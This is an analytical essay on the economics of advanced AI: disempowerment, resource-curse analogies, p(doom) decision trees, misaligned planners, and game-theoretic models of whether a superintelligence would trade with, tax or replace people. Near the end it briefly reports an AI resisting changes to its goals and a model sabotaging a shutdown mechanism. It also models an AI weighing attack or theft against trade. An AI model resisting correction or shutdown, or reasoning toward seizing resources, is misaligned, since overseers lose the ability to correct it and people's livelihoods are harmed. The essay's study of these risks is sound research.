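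This finding is bad news for anyone living under an autocrat funded by AI. Omanis got their clinics at least partly because the regime feared losing power, and AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that fear. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who has bought off the population can always return to repression. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare systems to be more durable, because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally around, but that protection also depends on the ruler having reason to fear those opponents.

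Fear of an uprising doesn't always lead rulers to share wealth generously, either. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, that a small share can trigger it, and that direct payments to people prevent it most effectively. Fear would therefore give a ruler reason to pay people well, but a ruler whose machines could put down any uprising would not need to pay them at all.

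Norway is the most hopeful case. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in April 2025, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. When the country discovered oil, it was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not. Having a strong democracy before the wealth arrives therefore matters a great deal, and the leading AI countries that are already democracies start from a better position than Equatorial Guinea did.

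Norway is still an imperfect test. Oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue, so the government also depends on taxpayers, and it needs people to staff its ministries, police and army. No country has yet run without needing its citizens. Oil also runs out, which gives even autocrats a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them. Drago and Laine think AI would give autocrats no such reason.

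The evidence that resource wealth harms people on average is weaker than the name "resource curse" suggests. Most statistical studies associate resource wealth with worse health and education, but Eibl and Hertog explain that many of them compare oil states with other countries of the same income per person. Oil inflates that income, so these studies end up comparing a country that recently struck oil with one that grew rich by developing its industries and schools. A few studies avoid this mistake and find that resources improve human development. The evidence suggests that people fare badly when they have neither strong institutions nor a credible way to threaten their government, and full automation would weaken that threat everywhere. But it doesn't support a general law that governments neglect people they don't need.

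### Votes, vast output and generous owners

The simplest reply is that people will still have the vote. Trammell and Patel argue that as long as democracy lasts, full automation makes redistribution easier. Governments would no longer need to let people keep large rewards as an incentive to work hard, and the public already sees inherited wealth as less deserved than earned income. Drago and Laine are more pessimistic, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes large past reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly ever to political choice. But past governments had to worry about discouraging work, so voters in a fully automated economy may be able to reduce inequality more than this history suggests.

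The reply assumes that an elected government can enforce its decisions against the owners of the machines. The police and the army would have to obey the law, even if they were mostly machines built by a few companies. Trammell and Patel suggest that people could also get power from the ability to destroy. If many people could engineer a biological weapon, the rich might have to give them a say. In a comment beneath the essay, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author answers that such weapons mostly endanger people, and that a state running on machines would have less and less to fear from them. Such a state would also have a reason to keep its population small and confined. The comment is right that the threat of such weapons would be a terrible foundation for democracy. Legal control over the machines that enforce the law looks far more promising, though someone has to establish it while officials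 and soldiers are still people.

A second reply is that even a small share of a vast output is a lot. After 40-fold growth, a government could give the whole population its former income and leave 97.5% of output to the owners. This assumes that the owners or the government will give up the other 2.5%, and that this share will still buy enough after land rents have risen sharply. The first assumption is weaker. Equatorial Guinea's rulers had about as much resource income per person as Oman's, so they could have afforded similar clinics, but they did not provide them.

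Owners might also be generous, and each would have so much that very few would need to be. Generous owners save less, so in the long run misers would own nearly all the wealth, but the generous could still give more every year. US law requires charitable foundations to spend 5% of their assets annually. With returns of 20%, a foundation could do that and still grow by about 15% a year, and so could its grants. Trammell and Patel in fact expect charitable trusts to own a growing share of the world, especially the ones that spend slowly. But the recipients would depend on donors and their heirs staying generous, with no way to make them keep giving.

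### How the economy, culture and state could weaken together

Each of these replies relies on one part of society to correct another. Voters are supposed to make up for lost wages, and public opinion to keep owners generous. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken all these parts of society at once. People influence institutions openly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions can't work without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

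Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy. If wages disappear and nothing replaces them, companies will produce for whoever has the money instead. In government, police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd and officials can delay carrying out a cruel order, but machines built to obey would do neither. Laws that AI drafts and interprets might also become too complicated for citizens to use without AI's help.

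Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to cover beliefs and customs as well as art and media. Until now ideas have needed people to pass them on, which limited the harm they could do, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can also create ideas, spread them and respond to them, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers. An early example that did little damage is "Sydney", the volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts entered later models' training data. Other companies' models were then easy to push into the same behaviour, which was part of the reason the persona spread.

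Trouble in one area can make the others worse. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying for looser rules and on advertising that makes the change seem normal, which lets it replace more workers and earn more. Attempts to fix one problem can also create another. If the state replaces lost wages with a basic income, citizens depend on it for their income, and it no longer depends on their taxes. If it protects people from AI propaganda by controlling what they hear, it gains power over the opinions that decide elections. Giving voters more direct power avoids this problem but makes the state more vulnerable to anyone who can manipulate voters.

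All this shows how the damage could spread, but not how fast or how far. Influence can also work in people's favour. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as an example of money corrupting politics and culture, but governments eventually restricted smoking anyway. Their stronger argument is that the economy, culture and state would all stop needing people at about the same time. When one institution fails today, the others still depend on people who can demand a remedy, but under full automation perhaps no institution would depend on people.

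### Losing a say and losing a living

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer, but their share of wealth and of economic decisions shrinks | People can't afford land, energy or other necessities |
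| Culture | Human art flourishes in niches, while AI makes most of what people see | AI-driven culture manipulates people or becomes incomprehensible to them |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but votes change very little | The state ignores citizens' interests or treats citizens as a threat |

They compare the relative kind to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools help artists from these cultures produce more elaborate work and reach a wider audience, but the cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

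Compounding wealth alone causes only relative disempowerment for families that own something. In the savings example, the slower saver became much richer, but the faster saver ended up with 200 times as much. People who start with nothing and receive no transfers risk absolute disempowerment, and so could small owners if richer buyers drove up the price of land and energy faster than the small owners' incomes grew. People who are comfortable but have no say are still at risk, because they can't do much if their rulers later stop paying them.

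### Where controlled AI becomes loss of control

In the account so far, somebody has been in charge. Kulveit and colleagues go further and describe an economy that ends up devoting almost all its activity to vast computing projects whose goals mean nothing to people. By that stage the owners have lost control too, since an owner who understood such a project and could stop it would probably stop paying for it.

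The competitive pressure to delegate that Growiec and Prettner describe could gradually bring a company to that point. Drago and Laine imagine a late stage in which a board dismisses even its chief executive because AI runs the firm better. The board still has control if it understands enough to know when to replace the AI. Even if every AI system has followed its instructions, the board loses control when nobody else can run the business or when the directors can judge the AI only by asking another AI.

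Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Those figures would measure how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take back control. A company could test that by running for a month without the AI, although the companies that depend on it most would be the least willing to try.

While people control AI, they could in principle redistribute its earnings through a vote or a revolt, or its owners could choose to share them. If the owners also lose control, they can no longer decide whether any of AI's output goes to people.

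## What people receive when AI decides what is produced

Everything an economy produces goes to either people or machines. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, treats the two alike and writes

Xₕ + Xₘ = Y

where Y is output, Xₕ is the part that people absorb, and Xₘ is the part that machines absorb to maintain, improve and multiply themselves. While people have control, they decide how to split output, and they give machines electricity and spare parts because the machines will produce more for people later. After a takeover, AI decides. Suppose output rises from 100 to 1,000 while the machines' part rises from 40 to 980. The people's part falls from 60 to 20. The economy has grown tenfold, and if people need 30 to stay alive, many of them starve during the boom.

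As long as people own the machines, economists can ask how large output will be and which people will get it. In the land-rent example, about 2% of the new income was enough for people to break even. Once AI decides what is produced, people may not get even that, and economists can't infer from the size of output how much people have to eat.

### The decision tree and the probability of doom

Growiec and Prettner arrange the possibilities in a tree. Transformative AI arrives within a chosen period with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over with probability p₂. If it takes over, it is misaligned with probability p₃. If it is aligned, it is non-corrigible (not open to correction) with probability p₄. Two paths lead to doom (extinction or permanent disempowerment), so

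p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every probability is 0.5, the path through misalignment has a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the path through non-corrigibility has a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, so the total chance of doom is 18.75%. The total is moderate only because there is a 75% chance that AI never arrives or never takes over. Once AI has taken over, the chance of doom is three in four, because people need it to be both aligned and corrigible, and each has a probability of 0.5.

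These probabilities are illustrative. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four components, so they chose values that roughly reproduce the overall guesses of well-known people, which range from 0% to almost 100%. The components still matter because similar totals can correspond to very different economies. The table shows the outcomes for three of their combinations.

| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | No transformative AI | People keep control | Lasting benevolent takeover | Doom |
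|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 64.8% | 15.2% |

If the second row of the table is correct, it matters a great deal who will own the machines. Ownership will probably stop mattering if the third row is correct, and the urgent question is then what the AI considers human welfare to be.

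Growiec and Prettner give several good reasons to worry that p₃ could be high, though none of them gives an estimate of it. A very capable system can pursue any goal, so intelligence doesn't guarantee good values. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, because it can achieve more that way. People also don't know their own values exactly, so they would have to give the AI a stand-in such as GDP per person or reported life satisfaction. Such measures tend to stop tracking what people care about once somebody tries hard to maximise them, and after a takeover nobody could replace a badly chosen one.

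The formula also counts every misaligned takeover as doom, and the tree has no branch in which people live tolerably after one. If they had an even chance of doing so, the 18.75% would fall by half. Whether they would have any chance of this depends on what the AI does with the economy's resources.

### Replacing one letter in the planner's problem

Economists often imagine a benevolent planner who chooses how much people consume now and how much the economy invests for later. Growiec and Prettner give the planner this problem, starting at the moment of takeover:

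maximise ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) M(t) dt, subject to K̇ = Y − C − δK

Here C(t) is human consumption at time t, u is the well-being it brings, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and M(t) is the probability that humanity is still alive. Under the constraint, the stock of machines K grows by whatever remains of output Y after consumption and wear and tear, δK. An aligned and corrigible AI solves this problem and keeps M(t) at 1. People live in abundance for as long as the AI runs the economy, and Growiec and Prettner expect the economy to grow faster than it would if people made the decisions.

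Now suppose the AI cares about some other good, C†. The traditional example is paperclips. The AI's problem becomes

maximise ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(C†(t)) dt, subject to K̇ = Y − C† − δK

This is the same problem with a different good. If the function u has the same shape and the two goods cost the same to make, the AI saves the same fraction of output, builds the same number of machines and achieves the same growth. Output would be the same if every worker died, because machines already do all the work. An economist with data only on output, investment and growth couldn't tell whether people were living in luxury or extinct.

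This is the strongest form of the case that control comes before economics. Any output that goes to people can't go to C†, so the AI gives them nothing, even if it doesn't hate them and production doesn't fail.

### Whose welfare a benevolent AI would serve

Even an AI that cares about people has to decide how to combine the welfare of billions of them, and Growiec and Prettner compare three rules. An AI that maximises total welfare favours a large population as well as a happy one, while one that maximises average welfare is indifferent to population size. An AI that cares only about the worst-off person takes from the rich until everyone has the same.

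The total rule can leave people poor. Suppose output is fixed, well-being is the logarithm of consumption, and a person at subsistence has a well-being of zero. An AI that could choose the population would then keep adding people until each consumed about 2.7 times the subsistence level, however large output was. The average rule favours a small population, and Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI could pursue this by anything from birth control to killing. Their version of the rule also ignores how consumption is divided, so one person could receive nearly everything. Under the worst-off rule, a shareholder would receive nothing extra for a lifetime of careful investing.

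A parliament can revise such a rule, but people could not vote out an AI. Many people could therefore do badly even if the AI sincerely served humanity as a whole.

### Five ways a takeover can fail people

The AI may not care about people at all, as in the paperclip example. An AI that valued only computation might cover farmland with solar panels and data centres. In the model, people's consumption drops to zero at the moment of takeover, so they die at once. In reality, people have stored food and converting the world's farmland would take time, but the delay would help them only if they could use it to stop the AI.

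An AI's goal could also include most of what people need but leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares this failure to the story of King Midas, who starved because he asked for gold and forgot about food. The paper proves that if the AI settles on a final plan, every good missing from its goal ends up at its minimum. If a missing good were still above its minimum, the AI could score higher by diverting some of the resources used for it to a good included in the goal, so its plan would not be final.

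"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website scored on advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of its community. Because space and attention are limited, the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. The best possible total is 20, with 5 for each. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement gives those two about 7.1 each, and if the others can fall to zero, the total is 14.1. The site still has some value because the scores are added together, so a high score on one can partly make up for a low score on another. But no amount of housing makes up for having no fresh water, oxygen or vitamins.

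An AI that defines people's needs incorrectly may still keep them alive for years. For example, its definition of food might omit a trace nutrient that people get by accident as long as it feeds them ordinary crops. They would die after the AI invented a cheaper food without that nutrient.

An AI can also include too much in its measure of human welfare. If it counts every intense pleasure, and somebody or the AI itself discovers a drug that brings bliss but eventually kills, the AI would supply plenty of it. Growiec and Prettner also mention bacteria that are useful for making energy but deadly to people. People die at once if the harmful good already exists, and otherwise after its discovery.

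The danger can build up slowly even when the AI has its definition of consumption right. Faster production may bring more pollution, more warming or more chances of a catastrophic accident. In earlier models with people in charge, they notice the growing danger and spend more on safety, so the risk rises and later falls. An AI whose goals became fixed before anyone recognised the danger might never make that correction. In one version, the yearly risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at rate g, humanity's expected remaining lifespan is

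√(π / 2εg)

where ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk. Take growth of 30% a year and, for illustration, ε = 0.001. The risk is only 0.3% a year after a decade and 3% a year after a century, yet the expected lifespan is about 72 years. Extinction is eventually certain, though its date is random. Some side effects may stop short of killing people, such as the loss of purpose and social ties in a world that people no longer understand or influence.

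Finally, the AI might stop working. It could, for instance, modify itself so that it registers unlimited success without doing anything. People would then be left with factories they could neither operate nor repair, and would have to rebuild what they could by hand. This could kill everyone, depending on how much practical knowledge, simple machinery and farmland remained, so people could prepare for this failure better than for the others.

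### How people could starve without an enemy

The planner's problem has one AI with one goal, but a market with many AI systems could lead to a similar result, because people and machines need some of the same scarce resources. According to Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek fears that superintelligent machines, or artificially enhanced people, could take a growing share of these resources and push ordinary people below subsistence. A machine economy that doubled its energy use every three years would use about a thousand times as much after thirty years. Its companies could deprive people of electricity, land and water without attacking anyone, by outbidding them or by taking these resources where nobody enforced a price.

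Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, explain how machines could come to absorb so much output while companies are still trying to make a profit. As Hadfield and Koh (2025) summarise the model in *An Economy of AI Agents*, AI can make either goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines make more copies than they should, and buyers can't always tell them from good ones. If mutants start as one machine in a hundred and grow in number by 10% a year, while the rest only replace themselves, mutants make up just over half of all machines after 50 years and more than 99% after 100. In the model's only stable outcomes, AI produces AI and human consumption falls to zero.

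The result depends heavily on machines being hard to inspect, as Ely and Szentes emphasise. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) raises two further objections to the draft. Rising costs could make it harder for powerful machines to keep reproducing, and people could use contracts that work better than simply destroying a mutant. The point about contracts is persuasive while people are in charge. A company that paid only for goods delivered to human customers would soon notice machines that delivered none. Such a contract would be much less useful once the customers were machines too.

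*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses a story called the "production web" to show how an economy could stop serving people without anyone deciding that it should. Competitive pressure leads companies to hand their management to software, and the automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they close deals faster. Eventually a group of companies in mining, construction, energy, freight and manufacturing can supply everything the group needs, without human workers, suppliers or customers. For example, the mine sells metal to the robot maker, the robot maker sells robots to the mine, and both buy power from a company that buys robots and metal.

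At first, goods become cheap, living standards rise almost everywhere, and many people who lose their jobs receive enough money to retire. Andrew Critch's earlier version of the story, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), includes a variant in which automated organisations build 100,000 free houses a day and give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from demanding regulation. High consumption is therefore poor evidence that people are still in control. A company may be generous because it serves people or because it still needs their permission. Critch and Russell imagine worried directors who can't tell which.

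The companies learned their goals, roughly profit, size, market share and status, by imitating human managers. Pursuing those goals benefits people only while people are worth having as customers or can interfere. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' sites are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which people need more than machines do. At best, people shut the companies down and then face decades of hardship and possibly famine. At worst, they fight the companies and lose, or die before they can organise.

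In this scenario, competition is enough to explain why companies automate, but it doesn't fully explain how their shareholders lose their money. An automated mine still has owners, and if they could collect its profits, they would spend some of them on food and houses, giving other companies a reason to supply those things. Automated companies could stop supplying people only if the owners' claims had already become unenforceable, or if managers reinvested all the profits and the owners couldn't replace them.

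### How much depends on a single dominant AI

Growiec and Prettner expect one AI to dominate eventually, because software can be copied on to all available hardware and an AI with a small lead could use that lead to improve itself and pull further ahead. If they are wrong, the planner's problem doesn't describe the whole economy, but people aren't necessarily safer. In the production web no single AI is in charge, and in Critch's variants competition leads to much the same outcome whether managers, engineers or banks are automated first.

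In a review posted beneath Critch's essay, a reader objects that Critch assumes the most efficient companies always win. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against firms they dislike. These are fair reasons to expect the change to be slower and less complete. But in one variant of Critch's scenario, countries that regulate loosely attract the automated companies and grow rich, until stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Customers in one country may have little power to prevent that.

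*The Selfish Machine*, a reply to the claim that natural selection favours AI over people, makes the more fundamental objection that people choose which AI systems to copy and can choose obedient and docile ones, so even ruthless competition need not produce selfish machines. It concedes that AI reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) returns to the argument in discussing a new paper by the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The objection is a good one as long as people do the choosing. But in the production web, most of the buyers choosing between AI systems are other automated companies, which have no reason to prefer a machine that is kind to people.

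Having several AIs could help if at least one were aligned. Suppose this AI starts with a tenth of all capital and grows at 16% a year because it spends part of its output on people, while its rivals reinvest more and grow at 20%. After 50 years its share of capital has fallen to 2%, but its capital has grown about 1,700-fold. It could give people more manufactured goods than they could use. Its rivals might still outbid it for land and energy, because its share of capital matters more there than its absolute wealth.

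### Fixed goals and protected resources

Several of the failures are fatal mainly because nobody can correct them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a person can revise the AI's goal at regular intervals, the AI makes that person better off even when each version of the goal is incomplete. For example, when the AI starts to neglect water, the person adds water to the goal. The result is theoretical and assumes that the AI accepts the revisions.

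An AI has a reason to resist changes to its goals, because with different goals it would later produce less of what it values now. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude resisted such a change. Hadfield and Koh cite 2025 tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, but they also cite research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences. If far more capable systems also lack stable preferences, it is wrong to model AI as pursuing one goal forever. This weakens the prediction that an AI would turn all resources into paperclips. People still wouldn't have a dependable income, because an AI whose goals drift could start feeding them and later stop.

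Protected resources would make a bigger difference. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result guarantees severe harm only when the supply of a neglected good can fall far enough. If people kept farmland, fresh water and power stations that the AI could not touch, they could survive an indifferent AI, or one whose goals left out water, and would have something to live on if it stopped working. These reserves would be less useful against a change in the atmosphere, which nobody can fence off, and useless against a lethal virus.

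Somebody has to enforce the protection after people have lost the power to do so. An AI's own goals might include it, or a rival AI might defend it. Otherwise, the solution to the planner's problem leaves people with no land, because even a tiny reserve is land the AI could use for something else. But this result assumes that seizing the land has no downside for the AI and that people have nothing to offer in exchange for keeping it.

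## Why an AI outside human control might still trade with people

Taking things by force usually has drawbacks, because the owner may fight back, destroy the goods or stop making more of them. An AI that cares nothing for people could therefore still do better by paying them, or by taking only part of what they have. People could then survive a takeover by such an AI.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the most complete version of this argument. He uses "superintelligence" for a computer system with abilities far beyond those of the best humans. He concedes to pessimists that it will be misaligned, will want as many resources as it can get and will be much stronger than people, and denies only that it must therefore take everything.

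### The choice between trading and stealing

Thompson's AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It gives human welfare no weight. It can buy the zinc at the market price with money, work or computing power, or it can steal it. If it steals, people can accept the loss or spend resources to recover the zinc and punish the AI, for example by fining it, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access.

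| The AI's move | People's reply | The AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | None needed | Eₐ | Eₕ |
| Steal | Accept the loss | Sₐ | −Hₕ |
| Steal | Punish | −Pₐ | −Cₕ |

The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft, so Sₐ > Eₐ > −Pₐ. People always prefer trade. Before it chooses, the AI works out how people would respond to a theft. They will punish it only if punishment costs them less than the loss (Cₕ < Hₕ). If the zinc is worth 10 to them and punishment costs 4, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If punishment costs 15, people will put up with the theft, so the AI steals.

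This result holds whatever the AI's goal is. It will get more of what it wants by choosing the most profitable way to acquire resources, and the threat of punishment can make trade more profitable than theft. Thompson applies the same reasoning to fraud, blackmail and pollution. He also accepts that people would tolerate some thefts, as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. An AI might exploit this by stealing in amounts too small to be worth punishing, though a government that noticed the pattern could punish one small theft to deter the rest, even if the punishment cost more than the theft.

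As long as people can punish the AI, they haven't completely lost control of it. Thompson next considers what happens when they can't.

### When punishment no longer works

Suppose the AI is too strong for any government to control but has equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. People can't resist the local AI, but they can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. If the local AI takes everything this year, they move that part for good, and from then on the AI gets only what is left. It may do better by "skimming", which means taking little enough that people stay.

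Let Sₐ be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, sₐ what it gets in each later year, and Tₐ what it gets each year by skimming. Let δ be the value it places on a unit of zinc next year relative to a unit now. The AI skims if

Tₐ / (1 − δ) ≥ Sₐ + δsₐ / (1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ (Sₐ − Tₐ) / (Sₐ − sₐ)

Suppose that taking everything yields 100 in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, while skimming yields 40 every year. The AI then skims if δ is at least 2/3.

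Suppose the AI has no rivals, or colludes with them, so people have nowhere else to go. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, in which a ruler who can take a share of his subjects' output every year has a reason to keep them productive. The AI therefore sets a tax that leaves people enough to make further work worthwhile. The formula is the same, with the tax in place of skimming. If the AI takes everything, people stop digging more zinc than they need, and the AI's later income falls. The AI might even commit itself to a fixed tax, so that people feel safe enough to invest and produce more.

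Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. But an AI that expects a rival or its own successor to displace it within a year has a strong reason to take everything it can right away. His argument is therefore stronger for a lone AI than for one with competitors.

The AI does not trade in either of these cases, because it takes zinc and gives nothing back. Thompson acknowledges that slavery would fit the second case, and argues that a rational slave-owner would provide food, health care and education wherever these raised output. This incentive would protect people from pointless cruelty, but it would give the AI no reason to keep anyone too old or too ill to work.

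In the last case, the AI has one chance to take what people have and no stake in what they produce later, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims on the same people. Thompson adapts a model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. If people produce a large surplus, the AI steals it, so they produce only enough to live on. An AI that wants more zinc has to pay in advance. People then keep their promise to deliver, because otherwise the AI would take back what it could. It pays if

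β ≥ Iₐ / Eₐ

where β is the weight it gives to zinc that arrives later, Eₐ is what it gains from the deal, and Iₐ is what it gains by ignoring people and using its time elsewhere. If the deal is worth 10 and ignoring people is worth 6, the AI pays as long as β is at least 0.6. Otherwise it leaves them alone, and they live at subsistence.

| People's position | Patient AI | Short-sighted AI |
|---|---|---|
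| They can afford to punish theft | It trades | It trades |
| They can't punish theft but can move to a rival | It takes a little every year | It takes everything once, they leave, and the rival takes less |
| They can neither punish theft nor leave | It taxes them every year | It takes everything it can, every year |
| The same, but the AI can take only once | It pays in advance | It ignores them, and they live at subsistence |

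The worst outcome therefore requires three conditions at once: people have no credible way to punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. Thompson's payoffs don't quite support his claim that human welfare gets worse with each case. In the last case, a patient AI gives people Eₕ, the same payoff as in the first case and more than they keep under a tax. That result also depends on the game limiting the AI to trading with people, stealing from them or ignoring them. A strong AI could also force people to work, which would make their threat to stop producing much weaker.

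### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider an earlier stage, when AI is strong enough to fight people but can't be sure of winning. They define AGI as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that the classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily. An AI that can't be sure of winning instead has to weigh what it could gain against what it could lose.

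Salib and Goldstein argue that existing law pushes humans and misaligned AIs towards conflict. An AI system is its owner's property, and a misaligned one is worth less to the owner than a better-aligned replacement. In an interview, AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib compares a system that does what its owner wants 80% of the time with one that does so 70% of the time. Companies will switch off or retrain the worse system, and the state will support them if it resists. Threatening such an AI with punishment achieves little, because it already expects to lose everything.

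The two sides therefore face this choice, in which "attack" includes switching the AI off or retraining it:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack, and each ends up with 1,000 instead of 3,000, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

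Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked, and courts can enforce deals of that size. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals both have more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable, and it would benefit the AI only at people's expense.

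Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of this calculation and suggest that including it would generally mean only that more deals were needed. But if each deal is worth a fraction δ of the one before, even endless trade is worth no more than 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. How demanding that is depends on how often the two sides trade. At a discount rate of 10% a year, trade would have to bring each side about 500 a year, a tenth of what it could win by attacking. Mutual attack is also a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Each side therefore has to trust the other to keep the peace, and rights make that trust worthwhile without creating it.

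The proposal has some empirical support. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these studies concern groups of people, who usually continue to have something to sell one another, so they are weak evidence of how a partner that could eventually produce everything itself would behave.

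Barnett (2024) makes a similar proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He thinks that an AI with legal freedoms would have less reason to deceive people, because it could pursue its goals openly and get rich within existing law. For example, an AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible could buy zinc legally. If it attempted a coup instead, it could lose everything, and each accomplice would make discovery more likely. This gives an AI that might lose a fight a persuasive reason to stay within the law.

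Even if AIs trade with people, people might not stay in control. If AIs reinvest nearly all their income while people spend most of theirs, AIs will eventually own almost everything. People could lose control of the economy gradually, through lawful purchases alone. But they would still own whatever they hadn't sold, and would have had time to decide what to keep.

### What people can offer when machines can do their work

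All these arguments require people to have something the AI wants, and full automation removes the most obvious thing, their labour. Thompson responds in a footnote that even an AI that was better than people at mining zinc might leave the job to them so that it could use its processing power to design nanomachines. This is the argument from comparative advantage, which guarantees some gain from trade but not enough income to live on. It also leaves out the possibility that the AI builds simple mining machines and gives those machines the land.

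Under that option, the AI in the earlier example seizes everything, which yields 100 in the first year, spends 200 on machines, and then collects 60 a year from them. The machines yield more than the tax of 40 because they don't need food or houses. The table shows each plan's total value to the AI, with later income discounted.

| Value of next year's zinc relative to this year's (δ) | Take everything | Tax people | Replace people |
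|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | −40 |
| 0.8 | 140 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | 440 |

In Thompson's model, an AI's patience protects people. Once machines can do people's work, patience can also endanger them, because a very patient AI will accept a large loss now to replace them for a permanent gain. With these numbers, the AI robs people if its discount factor δ (higher means more patient) is below about 0.67, taxes them if δ is between about 0.67 and 0.875, and replaces them if δ is higher.

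The cost of replacing people therefore matters a great deal. If the machines cost 1,000 instead of 200, the upper limit rises to about 0.98, so the AI keeps people for any δ between about 0.67 and 0.98. Even after full automation becomes possible, an AI would need people to run its mines, power stations and chip factories until the machines to replace them are built. This protects people during the early years, but the protection weakens with every robot the AI builds, and people who understood this might reasonably refuse to help build the robots.

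Sceptics often compare people to horses, which lost their jobs once engines could do the work for less than the cost of feeding a horse. In rich countries, most of the horses that remain are kept because people like them. The comparison is fair for human labour, but it leaves out what else people could bargain with. Unlike horses, people own land, mines and shares, and they can negotiate or threaten to destroy property.

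Salib and Goldstein agree that trade can keep people safe in the long run only if human labour remains valuable to AIs, and they describe when it would. Their example is an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of specialised chips, it gains by paying people to maintain its servers, because robots doing that work would use chips it needs for finding primes. People don't need chips to live, so the AI can pay them in things it has plenty of. If it is short of energy instead, people compete with it for energy, and it does better to take the power stations and let people starve.

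A field that feeds one server technician could instead hold solar panels. An AI short of chips has no use for the extra electricity, so it leaves the field alone. An AI short of electricity installs the panels and uses some of the power to run a robot technician. Investment can produce more chips but not more land, so a growing machine economy would probably overcome its chip shortage and later run short of land and energy. Human labour would then lose its value to the AI just as food became harder to obtain. One possible exception, which Salib and Goldstein call speculative, is that AIs trained on human writing might simply prefer people to do certain jobs. Cheaper machines couldn't remove that demand, but nobody knows whether it would exist.

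Full automation would not make the resources people own worthless, because zinc in the ground is valuable whoever digs it up. But people can sell a mine only once. Salib and Goldstein concede that trade in resources alone would keep the peace only until those resources had changed hands. People could instead rent out the mine for a yearly income, but an AI would have no reason to pay rent if nobody could evict it.

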